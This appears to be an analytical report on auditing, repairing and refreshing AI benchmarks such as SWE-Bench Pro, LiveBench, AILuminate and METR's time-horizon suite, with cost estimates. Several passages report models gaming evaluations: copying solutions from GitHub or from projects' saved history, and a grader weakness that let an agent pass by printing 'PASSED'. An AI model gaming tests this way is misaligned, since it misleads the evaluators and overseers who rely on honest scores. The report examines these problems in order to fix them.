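SWE-bench Verified came from an audit. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three people checking each one. OpenAI and the original benchmark's authors kept 500 that the reviewers considered sound (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the 500 were faulty.

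For the new audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked the 138 problems it didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

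The tests for one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. A working fix that gives the function another name fails with an import error.

Auditing the problems that a model often fails is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those problems. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, so 82 is the minimum number of faulty problems.

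OpenAI's first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. Faulty tasks like this one can be used to test for contamination before they are repaired.

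OpenAI then built an automated test in which GPT-5 had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered about a task. GPT-5 received each task's number, description, correct fix and tests. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information the target had revealed about the task. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and staff read the examples that OpenAI published.

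All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did both when given only a task's number.

Testing three models on 500 tasks takes at most 22,500 turns. At an assumed 5 cents a turn, including the judge, this would cost about $1,100, far less than the engineers' reviews. However, OpenAI published examples but no contamination rate, so evaluators can't use the results to correct a score. The method can also miss memorized material that GPT-5 fails to draw out.

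### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's tests had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with Claude doing much of the analysis. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer. The software had to check whether 3 was absent from a list of numbers, and the test expected "false" even though the list did not contain 3. A commenter later reported auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had raised this with the maintainers and received no reply.

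OpenAI's own audit followed in July 2026, the date that Dan and colleagues give for OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter went through the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

- AI agents ran the tests, inspected the software and studied failed attempts, several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
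- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before looking at the AI's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

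Some of these faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instruction called for one space where the test expected two. Although roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, one model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, either because the tests were lenient or because it remembered, guessed or copied the answer. In June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index after some models copied solutions from the projects' saved history.

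OpenAI had an interest in finding faults in SWE-Bench Pro, because GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 31 on it in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the benchmark's developers later found at least as many faults as OpenAI had.

On 22 October 2026, the official leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, still described the three human checks made before release and didn't mention OpenAI's audit. That month, however, Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, replied with a revised benchmark. They had repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and deleted 89, so the changes affected 66% of the original tasks.

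This figure is closer to OpenAI's 30% than it looks. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main problem was in the grading software or the environment, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when only a few mattered. Another 21 had miscellaneous changes. The remaining 212 tasks make up 29% of the benchmark, although they aren't necessarily the ones OpenAI judged broken.

### What the human reviews cost

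OpenAI hasn't published the hours or cost of its audits, but multiplying tasks by reviewers gives the number of reviews. The table assumes $75 an hour.

| Audit | Reviews | At 30 minutes each | At 1 hour | At 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 × 3 = 5,097 | $191,000 | $382,000 | $765,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 × 6 = 828 | $31,000 | $62,000 | $124,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 × 5 = 1,430 | $54,000 | $107,000 | $215,000 |

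Dan and colleagues provide the best public guide to the time per review. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task, which would cost $30,300 in total at the same rate. Some tasks went through two or three reviews, so a single review probably took less than two hours. The one-hour column is therefore a reasonable guess for OpenAI's audits, though it leaves out training, the recheck of reported faults and the researcher's time.

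The $30,300 is also only part of the cost of SWE-Bench Pro V2, since it appears to leave out an earlier round in which engineers revised 387 tasks.

Most maintainers could manage with fewer than five reviewers per task. If each reviewer judges a task correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Two reviewers, with a third added only when they disagree, are right 90% of the time and need an average of 2.3 reviews per task. On the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, this would take about 660 reviews instead of 1,430, saving around $57,000 if each review takes an hour. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, so a fourth and fifth reviewer would add even less accuracy than these figures suggest.

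### How much AI reviewers find and miss

AI reviews are much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment in one prompt and asks it to find contradictions. The researchers tried it on 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. Experts had already revised 17 of these, fixing 24 separate problems.

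The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of the 24 for $5.98. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 11 for 53 cents. Five models together found 20 in under 12 minutes for $14.38, or 29 cents per task. Using several models is worthwhile because they miss different things.

The five models also produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates, and someone has to read them. Tu and colleagues went through the 272 that didn't match an expert's revision in under an hour, or at most about 13 seconds each, which is enough time to sort reports quickly but not to investigate them properly.

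People and models miss different flaws. In one task, the reference solution leaves out two samples that the instruction never tells agents to exclude. All five models caught this, but the experts had not, perhaps because someone who knows the reason for a step can easily forget that it needs explaining. However, all five models missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio".

BenchGuard also found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, which had been through several rounds of expert review, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. In one task, the instruction required chemical structures in a standard code, but the grader checked for drug names.

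Buchanan and colleagues tested their workflow outside Terminal-Bench on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. The Harbor team checked all 34 by hand, including those the workflow had passed, so these tasks are a better test of what AI reviewers miss than the comparison with Terminal-Bench's repair list.

| AI-assisted audit | Compared with | Faults found | False alarms |
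|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Buchanan and colleagues) | Final list of repairs | 20 of 28 tasks | 15 of 35 flagged tasks |
| Harbor-Index (Buchanan and colleagues) | Manual review of all 34 tasks | 12 tasks, with at least three other faults missed | 2 of 14 flagged tasks |
| BIXBench, five models (Tu and colleagues) | Experts' revisions | 20 of 24 problems | Unknown |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Dan and colleagues) | Engineers' review of flagged tasks | Unknown | About 45 of 200 flagged tasks |

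In Harbor-Index, the workflow missed a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave different results on the same work, and a question with two plausible answers. Comparing files is unlikely to reveal any of these faults, which take subject knowledge or repeated grading to find. The workflow also missed two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. Maintainers should therefore audit shared code separately, since one bug there can affect many tasks.

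In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 26 of the false alarms were claims that an instruction gave away the solution. Many instructions have to describe the required behaviour in detail, and deciding when that detail gives away the solution is a matter of judgement.

Finding one fault can also lead an AI reviewer to miss another. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested models on records of agents' work that contained two known violations. The models reported exactly one violation in 62–100% of cases and both in at most 33%, depending on the model and the type of task. Results may differ for benchmark tasks, but it makes sense to audit a task again after repairing it.

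AI screening is more valuable for larger benchmarks. At two hours per task and $75 an hour, reviewing all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks by hand would cost $13,350. Reviewing only the 35 that the workflow flagged would cost $5,250 but miss eight known faults. Finding those eight would cost another $8,100, or about $1,000 each, which may be worth it because each task counts for more than one percentage point of the score. For the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a full review would cost about $110,000, so screening saves far more.

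A cheaper precaution is to review a random sample of the tasks that the AI did not flag. Checking 15 of Terminal-Bench's 54 unflagged tasks would cost $2,250, and the sample would contain about two of the missed faults on average. If the maintainer found two, they could infer that many more probably remain.

### Repairing a task or deleting it

When a task's instruction conflicts with its tests, a maintainer can change the instruction, change the tests or delete the task. Researchers disagree about which is best.

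To repair a faulty task, Dan and colleagues usually changed its instruction. Their rule was that the instruction must state any behaviour the tests check, but not how the reference solution achieves it. With one small exception, they left the tests alone, because weakening a test to match an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. If the tests were at fault, they deleted the task, as they did with 33 of the 34 tasks whose main problem was inadequate tests.

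The team also had a good way of checking repairs. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instruction alone, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed. Passing this blind check shows that the instruction contains enough information, but it may still contain too much.

Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. They argue that adding the tests' requirements to the instruction tells agents part of the answer. This was their main disagreement with Z.ai, whose earlier repairs usually changed the instruction. They adopted Z.ai's repair for only four of the 11 tasks both teams fixed.

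Whether to change the instruction or loosen the test depends on what the test checks. If it checks something a real user would care about, such as leaving a database unchanged, the instruction should include that requirement. If it checks an arbitrary detail, such as the name of an internal function, loosening the test keeps the task fair without hinting at the solution. Loosening a test takes more skill than changing the instruction, because a careless change can let wrong solutions pass.

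Maintainers can check new tests cheaply by running them on saved attempts. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of problems in less common programming languages, includes two examples. In one, three solutions by Claude Opus passed after maintainers removed overly specific requirements. In the other, the old tests covered only some of the required error types and accepted an incomplete solution, which failed once the tests covered more of them.

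Repairs should also work for every agent. Z.ai changed the environments of all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks so that they would run properly in Claude Code, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. But it added a note to five tasks telling agents that they couldn't read images directly, which would be wrong for many models. None of the changes in Terminal-Bench 2.1 were made for a particular harness.

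Deleting tasks is quick and adds little uncertainty to a large benchmark's scores. Going from 731 tasks to 642 raises the standard error of a score near 50% from about 1.8 points to 2.0. Deleting Terminal-Bench's 28 faulty tasks would have raised it from 5.3 points to 6.4 and removed 19 hard tasks, which are the most useful for comparing strong agents. Repair also usually takes less work than replacement. Reviewing a flagged SWE-Bench Pro task took about two hours, while a new task for KNOWS, the web-research benchmark, takes 9–18 hours of expert work.

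But a repaired benchmark can turn out to be too easy for the best models. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four tasks (99.4%). The revised benchmark still separates weaker models, which score as low as 87.2%, but it can't rank the best ones. Before paying for a full repair, a maintainer can check for this by examining the strongest model's failures. If nearly all of them come from faulty tasks, the repaired benchmark will be saturated on release.

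Cheating that task repairs don't prevent can also inflate old scores. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those once they blocked the site. The original grader also ran in the same container as the agent, so an agent could pass by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version lets agents contact only their own model and grades their work in a fresh container.

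Until repairs are ready, maintainers can publish a list of known faults and a second score that leaves those tasks out. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish both, along with its audit results and checks for leaked answers. If maintainers have saved the result of each attempt, they can calculate the second score without rerunning any model.

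## Replacing leaked and worn-out test items

Exam designers call a single question or task an item. A maintainer has to replace even a sound item once models have memorised its answer or all of them solve it every time, because its results no longer help to tell models apart.

### Deciding when an item is spent

Suppose four models each attempt five items ten times. Models A to D are ordered from weakest to strongest by their scores on the rest of the benchmark. The maintainer has also rewritten each item with different names and numbers, so it needs the same reasoning but has a new answer. The gap is the average pass rate of C and D minus that of A and B.

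| Item | A | B | C | D | Gap in percentage points | Passes on the rewritten version (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 50 | 3, 4, 6, 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 4, 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −40 | 6, 4, 3, 1 |

Item 1 has reached its ceiling and can be removed. Item 2 should stay because it separates the models well. Item 3 has a small gap because it is still too hard for most models, but it should also stay because it may become more useful as models improve.

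Item 4 has probably leaked. B and D do much worse on the rewritten version than on the original, while A and C do equally well on both. If the rewritten version were simply harder, A and C should have lost points too.

Item 5 needs an audit before anyone removes it, because stronger models do worse on it. The grader may be rejecting good answers, or the answer key may be wrong. Even experts write unreliable keys for hard material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that PhD-level specialists checking claims in research reports got 60.8% of the test claims right on their own, but 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing objections from AI agents.

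With so few attempts, the gap has a standard error of up to 16 points, so without other evidence, the results for items 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance. A maintainer should use more models where possible and retire an item only after two reviews give the same result. The extra work is small because only suspicious items need rewriting.

Safety tests need a different rule for items that every current model passes. If every model refuses to help with a particular crime, the item can't rank them, but a later model might still fail it. It makes sense to keep some of these items as a check, outside the main score. Retiring items can also leave a skill untested. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) is a method for identifying which abilities each question measures, so it could help a maintainer spot such gaps.

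Publication dates provide another test for memorisation. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) cites research showing that scores on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, dropped sharply for problems published after the models' training data ended. On older problems, scores were highly correlated with how often the problem appeared on GitHub.

A model may also score lower on problems published after its training cutoff because those problems are harder, so it helps to compare two models. Suppose one model's training data ended in June, and it solves 70% of spring problems and 45% of autumn ones. Another model, whose training data ended before spring, solves 50% and 45%. The autumn problems seem to be about 5 points harder, so memorization could explain the other 20 or so points of the first model's drop.

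### Where new items come from

A maintainer can collect recent material from public sources, write items in advance and keep them secret, or generate them with a program.

| Source | Labour | Privacy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated public material | Regular collecting, converting and checking | Public, but newer than some models' training data | Until enough new material appears |
| Private reserve | Expensive writing and review in advance | Secret, except from companies whose servers process the items | Almost none until the reserve runs out |
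| Program | Writing and testing the program, then very little | Each item is new, but developers can practise on the same type | Minutes |

LiveBench combines public material with generated items. It started with questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions, all with answers that software can check. White and colleagues planned to replace a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole benchmark would turn over in about six months. They replace the oldest and easiest groups of questions first, and loosely aim for groups on which the top models succeed 30–70% of the time. This rule takes much less analysis than tracking every item.

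New questions stay private for a month, so about 167 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions are unpublished at any time. A model that has memorised the published questions should do worse on the private ones. However, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so one month's results would reveal only a large effect.

Some of the material is also older than "monthly" suggests. The mathematics questions came from competitions held over the previous 11 months. White and colleagues changed the wording and the answer order, but a recent model could still have seen the original problems.

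### What a monthly refresh costs

Every model on the leaderboard has to answer the new questions, so White and colleagues limit it to the 40 to 50 best or most popular models, with about two versions from each family. Testing 50 models on 200 questions takes 10,000 answers a month, which they believe their institutions can easily afford.

They give no dollar figure, but if each answer uses 5,000 tokens at $10 per million, a monthly refresh that requires 10,000 answers would cost $500. A refresh that requires 10,000 agent attempts would cost about $18,000 at the average price per attempt on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

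The cost of labour is harder to estimate. White and colleagues say that many of their questions are quick to make because the process is mostly automated. Software tasks usually take longer, since someone has to build an environment and check the tests.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) automates this work to collect new software problems continuously. The team also runs every model itself, in the same simple harness, so it pays for the testing as well as the tasks.

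*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the method to more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages. The software finds past code changes in public projects, rebuilds each project's environment and runs its tests to check the solution. It determines the installation and testing steps once per project, then reuses them for all of that project's tasks, an average of about nine across more than 3,600 projects.

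People can't realistically review all 32,000 tasks, which would take 64,000 hours at two hours each, the time engineers needed for flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* instead labels possible problems in the tasks, such as inconsistent test results or incomplete descriptions. A maintainer could use these labels to pick 50 recent tasks a month and review them by hand for about $7,500, at $75 an hour.

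Many of the 32,000 tasks may also be old enough to appear in a model's training data. For a clean test, the maintainer has to select code changes made after the model's training cutoff and stop agents from looking up the solution online.

### Which series have kept their schedule

LiveBench's early updates were smaller than planned. The first added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132, or 13% rather than the planned sixth. White and colleagues' paper lists only these two updates, although its results include models from November 2024, five months after the benchmark's release. Unless that list was out of date, the updates weren't monthly.

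Later evidence is patchy. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, a third-party listing that was online in March 2026, gives 25 April 2025 as LiveBench's latest release. Updates may have stopped for a long time, or the listing may just have been old. *Position* (2026), a May paper about the evidence behind claims that a model is the best, still describes a sixth of the questions as being replaced each month, but this appears to restate the original policy.

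The series had either continued or resumed by late 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports a November refresh of LiveBench 2.0, with data from 6 November. This version is very different from the original, and agent tasks make up five of its seven parts. Gemini 4 Neon scored 87.4%, and the next two models tied at 84.9%. These scores are well above the original 30–70% target, so if that target still applies, many of the tasks are already due for replacement.

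According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the benchmark collects problems from programming contests and records when each was published. Evaluators can therefore limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ended. By late October 2026, however, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed LiveCodeBench under "Legacy Evaluations", along with the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students.

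LiveCodeBench may still be collecting problems despite the label. Adding new contest problems deals with leaked answers, but it may not keep a benchmark useful, even if the problems arrive on time. Contest organisers write for people, whose abilities change little from year to year, so this year's problems are probably about as hard as last year's.

### Items generated by a program

Programs generate several parts of the original LiveBench. In its Zebra puzzles, the model is given clues about a row of people and has to work out, for example, which hobby the Thai person has. A program can generate an arrangement of people, foods and hobbies, then generate clues that fit only that arrangement, so nobody has to solve the puzzle to get the answer.

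Another LiveBench program inserts common spelling mistakes into summaries of recent research papers, and the model has to restore the original text. The maintainer can make new questions just by supplying more recent papers.

If a program that generates test items takes 40 hours to write and test, it costs $3,000 at $75 an hour. Spread over two years of monthly batches, that comes to $125 a batch, plus the cost of running the models. But a bug in the program can spoil every item, so someone should still check a sample of each batch.

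Generated items are also easy to practise for. A developer with access to the program can create a million Zebra puzzles and train a model on them. The model has never seen the official puzzles, but its score on them may reflect this practice more than a general ability to reason. Because the program makes puzzles of similar difficulty, they will probably all become too easy for models at about the same time.

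### Private reserves and the speed of wear

Writing new items by hand takes far more work. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions between 1 April and 15 May 2026, mostly at a three-day workshop with 35 participants. The workshop alone took 105 person-days, or about one per question. At $75 an hour and eight-hour days, that time would cost about $63,000.

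The questions wore out quickly. Five leading models made one attempt each and left 41 questions unsolved. After 20 attempts by each of three models, 16 were still unsolved. Two models that spend much longer reasoning then made three attempts at each question, which left only two questions unsolved.

These numbers overstate how worn the questions are. A question counts as solved if any model got it right once, even if dozens of other attempts failed, and it can still help distinguish between models. But this test took place within about three weeks of the last questions being written, so a maintainer can't count on a hand-written reserve staying hard for years.

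A private set can also wear out without anyone reading it, because developers learn something from every score. Suppose a team submits 100 equally good versions of a system to a test with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average, just by luck. McGregor and colleagues report that the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, suspect that developers had overfitted to the private version after about 10,000 evaluations. Limiting submissions slows this wear but doesn't prevent it.

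### How AILuminate keeps its prompts private

AILuminate tests whether chatbots respond safely to requests involving 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy violations. It is run by MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 English prompts, randomly split into a practice set and a confidential official set of 12,000 each. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model does better on old prompts than on new ones, its developer may have overfitted it to the old ones.

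MLCommons bought the prompts from three main suppliers, chosen from more than 25 candidates. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism. Together they covered at most 750 prompts in four languages, so this was a check on the suppliers rather than on every prompt.

Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* gives a rare figure for how long such work takes. The company had six weeks to deliver its dataset, and MLCommons reviewed a batch each week. If Toloka supplied a third of the 24,000 prompts, it produced more than 1,300 a week. The six weeks don't include the time MLCommons spent choosing suppliers, so a maintainer should order replacements well before the reserve runs out.

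### The stewardship plan and its progress

In April 2026, MLCommons published a plan for keeping the prompts current, called the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System. Under the plan, MLCommons would replace prompts based on statistics for each one rather than on a fixed schedule. Signs that a prompt may need replacing include separating models less well than before, scores near the maximum, and results that have started to duplicate those of other prompts. MLCommons plans to measure these using item response theory.

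| Part of the system | In place for version 1.0 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | A reserve of unused prompts | Replacement triggered by each prompt's statistics |
| Balance | 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set | New checks of hazards, difficulty and language after every change |
| Writers | Paid suppliers | Staff, volunteers, approved members of the public and specialists, all with recorded qualifications |
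| Human review | When staff consider it necessary | Routine review of prompts that AI judges find hard, with targets for coverage |
| Records | Suppliers' notes, including any use of AI | A full history of who wrote each prompt, when, how and why |

Retiring prompts can distort the test by leaving some hazards with too few. If models learn to handle privacy prompts first, removing every easy prompt would leave fewer prompts for privacy than for the other hazards. Under the plan, the system would detect the shortage and order new privacy prompts.

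Human review could become a large cost. AI judges struggle with ambiguous or culturally specific prompts, and MLCommons wants people to handle these. If 5% of AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts needed review and each response took two minutes, reviewing one model would take 20 hours. Reviewing the 13 systems that had public reports at AILuminate's launch would take 260 hours.

MLCommons also relies on agreements with model providers, which it says are already in place, because thousands of dangerous-looking requests could otherwise trigger the providers' abuse detection and interrupt the test. However, providers may be able to recognise the test traffic and therefore record the prompts or treat them differently. AILuminate's rules require the advertised system to match the tested one, but enforcing this depends partly on developers' own declarations.

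Adding more writers should make the prompts more varied, but it creates another risk of leaks because each writer knows the prompts they wrote. The plan includes records and qualifications for contributors but no explanation of how MLCommons would deal with a leak.

The plan has no budget, replacement rate or numerical threshold for retiring a prompt, and it doesn't report any past rotations. MLCommons said it was building the first working parts during 2026 and promised a paper with the technical details. Neither that paper nor a progress report seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear how much of the system is running.

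MLCommons also calls the original 24,000 prompts "human-authored", which is hard to reconcile with its own paper. Ghosh and colleagues required suppliers to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt. McGregor and colleagues also list AILuminate among the benchmarks that intentionally used language models.

### How much weight BenchRisk's longevity scores can bear

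MLCommons supports its case with BenchRisk's longevity scores. It gives the median for 26 benchmarks as 5 out of 100, compared with 75 for AILuminate. (The rounded scores that McGregor and colleagues published give a median of 5.5.)

BenchRisk lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, and precautions reduce one or both. For example, letting developers run a benchmark an unlimited number of times has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70% and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. It scores the difference, 0.56, for this failure, while WinoGrande, a public question set without this restriction, scores 0. BenchRisk adds up these reductions and converts the total to a score out of 100.

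The scores therefore measure precautions rather than how long a benchmark lasts. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with the speed of improvement on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, but they acknowledge that seven is far too few to draw conclusions. The scores are also partly subjective. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.53).

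MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but at least six of its 11 authors also worked on the AILuminate paper. BenchRisk began as a list of problems with an earlier MLCommons benchmark and fixes for them, and many of those fixes went into AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this history probably biases the scores, with some effects favouring the benchmarks scored first and another working against those benchmarks.

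Still, AILuminate will plausibly last longer than a public question set, because its official prompts are secret and most of the other benchmarks' questions are public. But the exact score of 75 deserves little trust, especially when MLCommons uses it to promote its own product.

### Trusting items that outsiders can't inspect

Keeping test items secret makes their faults harder to find. Outside users and researchers found many of the broken tasks in Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the instructions and run the tests. Nobody outside MLCommons and its partners can do the same with AILuminate's official prompts. A company that gets a bad grade can't easily show that a prompt was unfair, and a customer can't check whether a good grade came from weak prompts.

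MLCommons partly addresses this by releasing 1,200 prompts, a tenth of its practice set, and sharing the full practice set on request. It drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so faults should be about equally common in both. If the 1,200 are also a random sample and reviewers find faults in 5% of them, the rate in the official set is probably between about 4% and 6%. This inference no longer holds once MLCommons rotates in prompts from new writers, unless it publishes a sample of those too.

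People also can't tell from public prompts whether the grading is sound. AILuminate's judge is a group of language models that MLCommons keeps secret, because a developer could use it to filter out every response that would fail. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can take an online practice test that uses the same judge and about half of the prompt set. They can use it to look for strange grades, but also to tune a model to the judge.

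MLCommons also replies that it can publish its methods even when it can't publish its prompts. Clear rules and records would help outsiders judge whether prompt selection was reasonable, but outsiders would still have to trust that MLCommons followed the rules. BenchRisk doesn't remove the need for that trust, because it accepts benchmark developers' statements about their precautions without requiring evidence.

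An outside auditor could inspect the official prompts and a sample of grades under a confidentiality agreement. MLCommons could also publish prompts when it retires them, much as LiveBench publishes its new questions after a month. Outsiders would then find some faults too late to affect the original grades, but they could check whether those grades were trustworthy.

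## Adding harder tasks and new human baselines

When a task leaks, a maintainer can often replace it with a similar one and keep the same design, grader and difficulty estimate. This doesn't help once the best models solve nearly everything, because a similar task will be just as easy for them. Maintainers then need tasks harder than any in the benchmark. Fewer people can write those, and they take longer to build and check. If the benchmark compares models with people, someone also has to pay people to attempt the new tasks.

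### The price of a human baseline

Suppose three people are each paid $100 an hour to attempt a task. The baselines cost $2,400 if each person takes 8 hours and $12,000 if each takes 40, not counting any failed attempts.

People often fail the tasks they attempt for a human baseline. The best-documented case is METR's time-horizon suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite's original 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems of about 8 hours each, and 66 were steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours, or about $253,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

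Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. Nearly all the hours went into the 558 attempts, so each success took about 8.8 hours of paid work, including time spent on failed attempts. The table applies the same success rate to tasks of three lengths.

| | 8-hour task | 40-hour task | 167-hour task (a working month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | $800 | $4,000 | $16,700 |
| Three successful baselines | $2,400 | $12,000 | $50,100 |
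| Failed attempts | $2,300 | $11,400 | $47,600 |
| Total | $5,500 | $27,400 | $114,400 |

These totals leave out the instruction, environment and grader. They also assume that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, which is too pessimistic if people give up early, but a 51% success rate is probably optimistic for a month-long task.

A maintainer can't save money by combining short tasks into a long one. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them at once. It thinks of a long task as something more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem. Having to work in sequence also makes long tasks slow to check, since a fault near the end may not appear until someone has worked for days.

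The choice of people matters as much as the number of hours. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing real issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 8 hours might therefore take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half. METR mostly hires skilled professionals who average about five years' experience and have never seen the task's code or data. It warns that their times probably overestimate how long an expert would need for similar work in a familiar job.

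Finding people who will work for a week without AI may also become harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain work, because they expected AI to speed that work up. People might well refuse long baselines for the same reason.

### How the suite reached its ceiling

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to its results:

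chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × log₂(H ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. That implies a k of about 0.6, which gives these chances for two hypothetical models:

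| Time the task takes a person | Model with a 12-hour horizon | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 96% |
| 8 hours | 59% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 69% |
| 40 hours | 26% | 50% |

The one-hour tasks barely separate the two models, so the estimate depends on the long tasks, and METR had few of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software tasks with estimated times above 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

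More attempts at the same 19 tasks wouldn't have narrowed this uncertainty much, because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If long tasks vary as much, the average success rate on 19 of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even with unlimited attempts. The gap between the two models in the table is only 21 to 25 points on tasks of 8 hours or more.

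Faulty tasks also distort results more when there are so few. Suppose all 19 tasks took people 16 hours and a model with a 40-hour horizon attempted them. If two had graders that no answer could pass, the model's success rate would fall from 69% to about 62%. An evaluator using only those 19 tasks would estimate its horizon at 28 hours.

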